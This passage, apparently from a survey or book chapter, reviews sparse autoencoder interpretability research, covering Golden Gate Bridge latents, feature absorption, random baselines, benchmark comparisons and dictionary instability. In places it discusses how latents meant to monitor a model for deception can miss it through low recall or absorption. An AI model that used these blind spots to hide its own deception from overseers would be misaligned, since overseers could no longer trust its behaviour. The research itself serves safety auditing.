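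Other latents correspond to combinations of concepts that people can understand but rarely treat as a single concept. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents for the word "the", including one for "the" in mathematical writing. A person would describe this with two concepts, "the" and "mathematics". Bricken and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty may favour the combinations, since it is lower for one active latent than for two, but they suspect that the model uses them too. The words that follow "the" in a mathematical text, such as "denominator", are easier to predict from the combination than by adding separate contributions from "the" and "mathematics".

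### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) moved from this toy to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The team trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

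Many latents in the larger dictionaries were *dead*, meaning that they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. The share was 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the dictionary of 4 million latents, and about 65% in the dictionary of 34 million. The largest dictionary therefore had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones, or nearly 12 million. Size still mattered, because the rarer a concept was, the larger a dictionary had to be to contain a latent for it.

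The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 tokens on which the latent was active, from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The latent was also active on Wikipedia's opening sentence about the bridge in languages such as Japanese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. This latent is closer to what people mean by a concept than one that responds to an apostrophe before an s.

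When the researchers fixed this latent at ten times its maximum strength, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the direction affects behaviour in line with its name. But real text never activates the latent that strongly, so we can't infer from this what it does at ordinary strengths.

Two latents for code are more informative, because code allows precise tests. One was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, and also on division by zero and invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Strongly activating it on correct code led Claude to predict an error message. Setting it to a large negative value on faulty code led Claude to predict the output the code would have produced without the mistake.

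The other code latent responds to functions that add numbers. It was active on a function called "bar" both when "bar" did the addition itself and when it only called another function that did. If the other function multiplied instead, the latent was inactive. When the researchers increased the latent's activation while Claude was working out a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. The latent therefore tracks what a piece of code does, regardless of its name or wording.

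These examples show that some latents match human concepts well. *EIS XIII*, a critique of Anthropic's SAE research as of May 2024, complains that Anthropic kept showing "lots of cherry-picked examples" instead of demonstrating that SAEs compete with other methods on practical tasks. The charge of cherry-picking is only partly fair. Templeton and colleagues say they chose examples with simple interpretations, but they also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons and found the latents significantly more interpretable on average. In a random sample of latents, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer, so the SAE wasn't just finding neurons again.

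The second half is harder to answer, because outperforming neurons shows little if a simple linear probe would also work. Templeton and colleagues measured the latents' specificity but had no rigorous way to measure their sensitivity, because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of text about an abstract concept. They could check that the bridge latent is active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages, but not how often a latent for deception is inactive when a text describes someone deceiving. They found latents for deception, power-seeking and flattery, and warned that a model may have such latents because it knows about lies, not because it tells them.

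OpenAI published similar work two weeks later. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. The researchers judged autoencoders by whether they recovered expected features, whether short explanations fitted the latents' activity, and whether each latent affected only a few things in the output. All three measures generally improved as the autoencoders grew.

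Cunningham and colleagues wrote of a larger ambition, *enumerative safety*, in which a full audit of the kind described in the first section would guarantee that a model won't do anything dangerous. That requires a complete dictionary, and Templeton and colleagues say theirs is incomplete. After later comparisons in which ordinary probes detected harmful intent better than SAEs did, some researchers came to see SAEs mainly as a way to find hypotheses to test.

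Work on SAEs has continued with more modest aims. In June 2026, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described an SAE trained on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn instead of on those of single tokens. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. An ordinary SAE's strongest latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's strongest latent concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is what a person checking the conversation would want to know. The concepts an SAE finds therefore depend partly on how much text its activations cover.

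### A debate about shared concepts

In June 2024, shortly after the work on Claude and GPT-4 appeared, alignment researchers argued about its implications in response to a post by John Wentworth, who later proved the theorem about shared hidden variables in the first section. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) traced most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. Wentworth uses the term to mean that most human concepts have a faithful, robust and reasonably short translation into the ontology of a powerful AI.

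Yudkowsky had written that an AI's thoughts are "utterly alien on a staggering scale", and that what goes on inside GPT-3 very likely wouldn't translate into anything people could understand. Wentworth gave this view a probability of perhaps 10–20%. He argued that if it were right, we couldn't reliably instruct an AI in human terms, because those terms would have no faithful counterpart inside it, and interpretability research would find only loose correlations that break down in new situations.

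One commenter replied that the SAE results had more or less settled the question in Wentworth's favour, because Anthropic and OpenAI had looked inside large models and most of what they found was obvious to a human. The commenter wasn't surprised, since language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and added that it wouldn't matter if the AI had many additional concepts, as long as it also had ours.

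Another reply called the results weak evidence. It disputed that SAEs extract "all" of a layer's concepts, that the latents match human concepts faithfully and robustly, and that they combine the way human concepts do. To show how much was missing, it noted that when reconstructions from OpenAI's largest SAE replace GPT-4's activations, the model predicts text only about as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power.

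The 10% figure is measured differently from the one Bricken and colleagues gave for their dictionary of 4,096 latents, which recovered 79% of the neurons' contribution to the model's predictions. Suppose a model has a cross-entropy of 2.0, deleting a layer's activations raises it to 7.0, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstructions raises it to 2.2. Compared with deletion, the SAE has recovered 4.8 of 5.0, or 96%. Yet training a model from scratch to reach 2.2 might take only a tenth of the original's computing power, because the last small improvements in a language model take so much of it. Neither percentage measures the share of the model's concepts that the SAE has found. The 10% figure does imply that the reconstruction leaves out much of what makes GPT-4 better than weaker models, and finding a latent for a famous bridge doesn't show whether the missing part is human-like.

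The first commenter conceded that the evidence was preliminary but maintained that Yudkowsky's description would not lead anyone to expect it. In Claude, the directions near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge stand for other places in San Francisco, much as a person would group them. The commenter seems right about ordinary language models. Yudkowsky's statement was about GPT-3, and the latents in a later and larger model of the same kind count against it. They are much weaker evidence about systems that learn mainly from something other than human text.

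Yudkowsky makes a narrower claim in his own comment under Wentworth's post. He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the world it has to predict. He expects more divergence in concepts about actions, and most of all in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. His example is "easy to understand", since what is easy depends on who is trying to understand it. He counts human values as heavily reflective. Wentworth replied a year and a half later that an AI might well have the concept "easy for a human to understand" because it helps predict people, but wouldn't use it in its own thinking as a person does.

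The SAE results provide almost no evidence about this narrower claim. The latents for bridges, Arabic script and coding errors all represent things in the text or the world. A latent for deception is more relevant, but it may represent Claude's concept of deception among people, which Wentworth would also expect to find. Researchers would have to show that the latent is active when the model itself deceives to tell the difference, and the 2024 examples don't show that.

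Gao raised the more basic objection that people overrate how explainable the latents are. A good explanation applies if and only if the latent is active. His team had found a neuron in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, that seemed to respond to the word "stop" but was inactive on most instances of it. It turned out to respond to "don't stop" and "won't stop". Other latents were active on some words in financial news and not on others, and the team couldn't say why. Gao expected the problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific.

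Gao proposed a demanding test. For every latent, a simulator would predict its strength from the written explanation alone. The decoder would turn these predicted strengths into an activation, and the rest of the model would run on that activation. If the explanations captured what the latents do, the model would still predict text well. The test takes a lot of computation because it requires simulating millions of latents on every token, and Gao predicted that practically all existing autoencoders would do terribly on it.

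## Do the latents match the concepts they are named for?

A latent's name is a guess about when the latent is active. Researchers can check this guess on labelled examples by measuring the latent's *precision* and *recall*. Precision is the share of the latent's activations that fall on the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent is active. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are French, and the latent is active on 50 texts, 45 of them French. Its precision is 90% and its recall is 45%. Researchers often combine precision P and recall R into one number, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.6 here.

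If a developer monitors a model for deception, low recall is more dangerous than low precision. Low precision causes false alarms, which someone will notice, but low recall means that some deception produces no alert at all.

A latent can get a high automated interpretability score even when its recall is low. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) uses a common version of the test, in which a language model reads a latent's description and guesses which of 100 passages activate it. Fifty do, and the other fifty are random passages that don't. Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of all passages and the latent is active on only half of those. All fifty active passages contain the concept, so the language model gets them right. Only about one in 200 of the inactive passages contains it, so the language model will probably get those right too. The latent then scores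 nearly 100% with a recall of 50%. If half of the latent's activations had nothing to do with its label, the score would drop to about 75%. For rare concepts, a high score is therefore reasonable evidence of precision but almost no evidence of recall.

### Why a latent for "starts with S" can miss "short"

Spelling is a good subject for testing recall because a word's first letter is not in dispute. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, prompts that named the first letters of a few words and ended with "dog has the first letter:". They recorded the activations at the last word and trained linear probes on them to recognise the word's first letter. Google DeepMind had published a large collection of SAEs for this model. For each SAE and each letter, the researchers picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest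 to the probe's.

No SAE did as well as the probes. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many.

In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, was active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as strong on this word, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero had a far larger effect on the model's answer than removing any other latent. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers first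 removed the S component from the latent's direction, which shows that a latent anyone would label "short" also carried the word's first letter to later layers.

Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption* and prove that the sparsity penalty rewards it whenever one feature implies another. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. For some number δ between 0 and 1, an SAE computes the strengths of two latents as

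a₁ = ReLU((f₁ − δf₂)·h), a₂ = ReLU(f₂·h),

and rebuilds the activation as a₁f₁ + a₂(f₂ + δf₁).

For any other word that starts with S, h = f₁. The strengths are 1 and 0, and the rebuilt activation is f₁. For "short", h = f₁ + f₂. The strengths are 1 − δ and 1, and the rebuilt activation is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂. Both rebuilt activations are correct, so δ doesn't affect the rebuilding error. It does affect the penalty, because the strengths for "short" add up to 2 − δ. The penalty is lowest when δ = 1, and the "starts with S" latent is then inactive on "short". If 25% of the inputs start with S, including 5% that are the word "short", the average total strength falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

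This proof lets the second latent's direction grow longer than 1, which can artificially reduce the penalty. But fixing the lengths doesn't remove the incentive, because a single latent along f₁ + f₂ still has a lower penalty than two separate ones, as in the earlier example of the activation (1, 1).

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training SAEs on simulated data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, absorption appeared. Absorption was partial when the general feature was present in 95% of the cases where the specific one was. The general latent was still active on inputs with both features, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1. Absorption also appeared in a variant of TopK, which has no sparsity penalty, because merging two latents into one frees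 a place for another latent.

Absorption is a more serious problem than *feature splitting*, a related effect in which several latents divide a concept between them. One SAE had separate latents for words that start with a lowercase "l" and words that start with a capital "L". A person can easily find both and combine them. With absorption, the exceptions are scattered over latents for particular words, and a person can't tell from the main latent which words they are.

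Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. They counted a case only if the main latents were completely inactive and a single other latent had a much larger effect than the rest, so they probably underestimated how common absorption is. Their test doesn't work after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the first letter to a later position in the text.

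The experiments on language models concern spelling, but many human concepts also imply broader ones, as "poodle" implies "dog". If absorption affects deception in the same way, a latent for deception could be inactive on the kinds of deception common enough to have their own latents.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Another way to test the labels is to check whether SAEs produce equally convincing ones when there is little or nothing to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the weights of Pythia models of many sizes in several ways, then trained SAEs on them. In many settings, the interpretability scores and the accuracy of the rebuilt activations were similar to those for the trained models.

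Many of these latents may simply respond to a single token, as in the shuffled one-layer model in the previous section. Such a latent is easy to describe, and the description predicts its activity well, even though the network has learned nothing about that token. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare SAEs with random baselines and measure how abstract the latents are.

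Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on simulated activations whose true features they knew. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, one for each feature, and the correct average number of active latents. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs, including JumpReLU, recovered almost none, yet explained about 67% of the variance. In one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

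The researchers then made some features thousands of times rarer than others, as in real text. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The designs may therefore miss rare behaviour, a problem that the percentage of variance explained did not reveal.

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training they had restricted. One version kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values, and another did the same with the encoder's. In a third, training could change the decoder's directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

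The table shows results for SAEs with 73,728 latents on the middle of Gemma-2-2B. The probing test finds the single latent that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, and measures its accuracy. The editing test might, for example, replace some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". It then checks whether the model places Paris in Japan (the intended change) and still gives French as the language spoken there (no unintended change), and averages the two scores.

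| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder stays near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Guessing, or an edit that changes nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, because they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each test. The baseline with a random decoder came close in probing but hardly improved on a useless edit. The baseline that stayed near its random start did well in editing but worse in probing. Across two models and several designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Some of the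 ties in editing are also weak evidence of a match, because in a later layer of the same model even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51, so there was almost no successful editing to match.

The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a given feature is typically about 0.02. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn far enough to reach 0.6 with that feature, so a baseline with this constraint can learn a great deal. The random decoder comes with a trained encoder, and the encoder determines when a latent is active, which is all an interpretability score measures. The random encoder is the fairest baseline for that score. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

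Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. The critique is convincing. With more than 70,000 latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so finding one good latent for a concept isn't impressive in itself. But the same weakness affects one of their own conclusions. They say that TopK's success on simulated data doesn't carry over to real models, because the baselines came close to TopK there. If these tests can't distinguish SAEs that have found the true features from those that haven't, they can't show that TopK has failed to find them.

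### Latents against simpler methods

Someone who wants to detect a particular concept cares more about whether the latents work better than the alternatives than about whether they are real. According to a summary by Peng and colleagues, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. It compared a classifier trained on Gemma-2-9B's activations with one trained on the latents of an SAE for the same model. The classifier trained on the latents did not do better.

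Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, since an SAE's output is computed from the activation and can't contain any information that the activation lacks. This explains why SAEs have no advantage when there are plenty of good labels. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried small samples, wrong labels and rare concepts, and the SAE had no advantage there either. If each latent stood for a human concept, a classifier would only have to pick out the right one or two, which should take few examples. These results are therefore stronger evidence that the latents often don't match the concepts people ask about.

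AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts in synthetic texts that did or didn't contain them. Four methods did better than an SAE on Gemma-2-2B. One was a linear probe (logistic regression on the activations), which is an alternative to an SAE for ontology translation. Another was asking a language model whether the concept was present, which is not really an alternative because it shows what is in the text rather than what the model under study represents.

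AxBench also tested steering. The model had to mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, when answering a question such as "where should I visit today?" A language model judged whether the answer was fluent, fitted the question and included the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt and fine-tuning the model on suitable answers both worked better than increasing a latent. Peng and colleagues point out that developers train language models to follow instructions, so a prompt is hard to beat. They also report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of SAE research in response to the negative results.

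The SAEs' poor steering in AxBench may be partly due to how the benchmark chose latents. For each concept, it used the latent that best predicted whether the concept was present, but the best direction for detecting a concept is not necessarily the best one for steering, as the first section explained. Peng and colleagues cite later work by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), who argue that SAEs steer well if one selects the right latents.

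Labels usually come from the texts that activate a latent, so they may be a poor guide to its effects. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the model's output vectors (the u_y in the softmax formula) to find which tokens the latent makes more likely. For example, one latent promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "cold". Liu and Deng counted a latent as coherent if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and, to the model, in meaning, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens.

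On average, about a quarter of the latents in each layer of two Gemma models passed. This share depends heavily on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set so that half the latents in one chosen layer would pass each of the three tests. The pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no latents in the early layers promoted a coherent set of tokens, but more than half did in the last layer. Liu and Deng found the reverse pattern for the input tokens that the encoder direction matches.

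They also removed individual latents while the model was running. In 88–100% of the pairs they compared, removing a coherent latent changed the score of its top token more than removing an incoherent one did. So the token lists of coherent latents do predict their effects. Many of the incoherent latents may have effects with no simple description in words, such as changing which earlier words the next layer attends to. The label for such a latent can accurately describe the texts that activate it without describing its effect.

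### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but observe that in all of them the researcher starts with a known concept and uses the SAE to detect it or act on it. They argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher doesn't yet know the concept is relevant, though the concept itself may be familiar. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks.

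In 2025, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on vectors that represented a large set of headlines, selected the latents that best predicted how much readers engaged with each headline, and had a language model describe those latents. Each description became a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention protests get more engagement". The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas or older techniques based on word counts and topics. People also rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

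In another example, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a close relative of the SAE to study a language model from Anthropic as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, they found active latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it". This suggested that the model chooses its rhyme in advance, and they confirmed it with experiments that changed the latents. A linear probe for "rabbit" could have found the same thing, but only if someone had thought to test for that word at that point.

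Poor recall matters less here, because researchers no longer need the latent once they have drawn a hypothesis from it. They can label the headlines for the concept directly and check whether it predicts engagement. If the latent's label was wrong, the hypothesis will probably fail. The objections from random baselines are also much weaker, since a hypothesis that holds up on new data is a good one wherever it came from.

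Researchers can use the same approach to audit training data. Developers teach models what people prefer using examples of people choosing between two answers from a language model. Movva and colleagues applied SAEs to such examples and looked for latents that predicted which answer people chose. Toxic answers won surprisingly often, while answers that emphasised environmental sustainability tended to lose. A developer who tested only for the usual problems might not have thought to look for the second pattern.

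Peng and colleagues' distinction fits the evidence well, but it gives up an important part of what translation was supposed to provide, which is a way to show that a model lacks a concept. An SAE that suggests ten concepts, eight of which turn out to matter, is a useful source of ideas, but it can't show that there are no others. If a concept is missing from the dictionary, or absorption has split it among dozens of latents, the search will return nothing, just as it would if the model didn't have the concept. An auditor can therefore use latents to discover a problem but not to rule one out. On current evidence, a linear probe is the better tool for checking whether a model represents a particular danger, but using one requires knowing what to look for.

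### Reserving latents for human concepts

If latents don't match human concepts on their own, we can train them to. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) first trains an ordinary SAE, then assigns a few extra latents to concepts from a fixed list.

In their experiment the list had six relations: a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They invented 1,000 people, wrote short biographies of them, and fine-tuned GPT-2 until it could answer questions about them. They then trained an SAE with 100,000 free latents and six reserved ones on the model's activations. After an initial phase that taught it mainly to rebuild activations, they added three terms to the training objective:

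1. A softmax over the six reserved latents has to identify the relation that the question is about.
2. A penalty discourages correlations between the reserved latents and the free ones, so that information about the relation doesn't leak into the rest of the dictionary.
3. A small additional network has to predict the answer from the reserved latents alone.

The method worked best in the middle of the model, at layer 6. Each relation had its own latent there, and the correct latent was the strongest for every training question. For questions with phrasings the SAE had not seen, the correct latent was the strongest 91% of the time. At the lowest layer the figure was 16.5%, no better than picking one of the six latents at random. An ordinary SAE spread each relation over hundreds or thousands of latents.

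Yang and colleagues also used the reserved latents to change the model's answers. For example, they asked where a person worked and added the direction of the "employer" latent to the activation. The edit counted as a success only if the model then named that person's actual employer. Swaps among the six relations succeeded 54% of the time at a strength of 1, 85% at a strength of 2, and 23% at a strength of 10. When the model gave the wrong answer at a strength of 2, it still gave the right kind of answer, such as another university, three times out of four.

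These results show that one direction can be used both to read and to change a relation, at least in a small model trained intensively on those six relations. They are weaker evidence about whether SAEs find human concepts, because a reserved latent is essentially a linear probe inside an SAE: it multiplies the activation by a vector, applies a ReLU, and is trained on labels. Yang and colleagues compare their method with an unsupervised SAE, so six ordinary probes and six steering vectors might have done just as well. Someone also has to choose the concepts and label examples, which SAEs were meant to make unnecessary. The experiment did not test questions that combine relations, such as which city someone's employer is based in.

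O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared unmodified latents with 16 ontologies about academic conferences, which contain 867 classes in total. In computer science, an ontology is a formal list of classes and the relations between them. Different people wrote these ontologies, so the same concept often appears in more than one. A reference list contains 174 matches, such as "Author" in one ontology with "Author" in another.

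The researchers turned each class into a text such as "Author is a SuperClassOf Presenter and hasRelatedPaper Paper" and gave it to a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. They recorded which latents were active and how strongly, and did the same with machine translations into French and Chinese. To remove whatever was specific to one language, they kept only the latents that were active in both English and one of the translations, and averaged their strengths. They calculated how similar these averages were for each pair of classes and correlated the similarity with whether the reference list contained that pair.

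| Description of the class | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Long | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Combining two languages raised the correlation in every case, though hardly at all for long descriptions in English and French. This supports the idea that some latents respond to meaning regardless of language, as the Golden Gate Bridge latent did. But even the highest correlation, 0.39, corresponds to only about 15% of the variance. Matching classes may also have similar descriptions simply because they share a name, as the two "Author" classes do, and comparing the words alone might find many of the same pairs.

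The latents themselves are harder to interpret than the correlations. Eleven latents were active on one long English description of "Author", and three of them were also active on the Chinese translation. If averaging isolates the concept, these three should have something to do with authors, but their automatic labels concern the token "Sant", numerical outputs, and the token "N". O'Reilly and colleagues acknowledge that the labels don't fit but still think the shared latents represent a purer form of the meaning. The labels may be wrong, or the similarity between classes may come from something other than their meaning.

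## Is there one dictionary, or many?

The tests in the previous section took a dictionary as given and compared its latents with human concepts. But an SAE's training starts from random weights, and researchers choose its size, so one model can yield many dictionaries. If two training runs on the same model produce different dictionaries, neither is simply the model's ontology. An auditor who finds no latent for deception in one dictionary can't know whether another run would have produced such a latent.

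Some differences between dictionaries, such as the order of the latents, are harmless. Translation needs stable units, but agreement between dictionaries doesn't show that their units are meaningful. A dictionary that just lists the model's neurons is the same every time, although few of its entries have a clear meaning.

### The same data and a different random start

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth-layer MLP in Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, and both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only their random starting weights differed. Because the order of the latents is arbitrary, they paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions,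 and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, 30% were shared. Most pairs either matched closely or had little in common, which gives some justification for the cut-off of 0.7.

The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off above zero. Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, compared with an average of 0.72, on a test of whether a language model could use the description to recognise the passages the latent responds to. The latent paired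 with it in the second dictionary responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English. Any single training run therefore misses some latents that a person would find meaningful.

How much SAEs overlap depends on their design and training. Overlap fell as the SAEs got more latents or more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared. SAEs can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for every SAE in its Gemma collection, which may explain why another team found close matches between SAEs on neighbouring layers.

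Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked what the unstable latents contribute. For each latent, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in a new run. Most of the ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions came from the stable latents. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms. Several runs could still find the same small subspace and divide it into different directions, so the unstable latents were not just noise.

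A three-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another finds (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The directions within each set are perpendicular, and no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the other. By Paulo and Belrose's rule, the two runs have no features in common, even though each set spans the whole space. A linear probe for any concept in that space would work equally well with either set.

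The low percentages therefore overstate how much of the model's information depends on chance, but naming latents one at a time is still as hard as the percentages imply, because a name applies to a single direction rather than a subspace. The weak effect of the unstable latents is only partly reassuring, because an auditor may be looking for something rare.

### What changes as a dictionary grows

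Dictionary size is a second source of variation. Larger dictionaries often show feature splitting, in which several latents replace a single one from a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found three latents for base64 where a smaller dictionary had one. If larger dictionaries only divided the same concepts more finely, choosing a size would just mean choosing a level of detail.

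In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If a latent carries information that the small SAE lacks, adding it should help the small SAE reconstruct activations. If it repeats information the small SAE already has, adding it should make reconstruction worse, unless the researchers remove the old latents that it duplicates.

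Both kinds turned up. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smallest SAE also made unusually large errors on text where this latent was active, so it had not captured the phrase even as part of a broader latent.

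To test whether SAE latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder directions in a large SAE's dictionary from a few of 2,304 more basic directions. The second SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The basic directions also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained on the model itself.

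They attribute this to the reward for sparsity. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them to represent a blue square, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it needs only one at a time, but then it has no latent for "blue".

The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts do not fully account for "Einstein". It is also reasonable for a translation to give "Einstein" its own entry, since people have that concept too. The larger problem is that no size of SAE gave a complete list of basic concepts. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the size that suits their task. This is sensible for a tool, but it makes the resulting ontology depend partly on the person using it.

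### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that all this variation is compatible with a single underlying dictionary. They are the same three researchers who calculated how many features a linear map can read, and they start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. Their postulate is that a model's representation of every input x is exactly

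f(x) = Az(x),

where A is a matrix with M columns, one for each *atomic* feature, and z(x) lists the features' strengths. No strength is negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any input. The matrix must also keep sparse lists apart, so that two different lists with at most K active features never give the same representation.

Their first theorem concerns uniqueness. Suppose that every set of K features occurs together in sufficiently varied proportions. Then any different dictionary that also describes every input exactly needs at least K active features for some input. If it is the same size as the original, it needs more than K, and if it is smaller, it needs at least 2K. For example, with a million features and 100 active at a time, a dictionary of 999,999 features would need at least 200 active features for some input. The identifiability theorems discussed earlier left an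 unknown matrix between the representation and its variables, but here sparsity removes that ambiguity.

Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. This person could save a word by replacing "tree" and "sidewalk" with "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree alone, they would need to say "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", which is no shorter than having the two ordinary words.

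The second theorem, the *recovery principle*, applies to SAEs that are too small to hold every feature. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features except the m most common. An SAE with m latents, the right K and a nearly optimal rebuilding error will recover every feature for which

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the SAE recovers more and more of the list, starting with the most common features. This requires that no feature always occurs with another, but a further theorem covers families in which a child feature such as "dog" always brings its parent "pet" with it.

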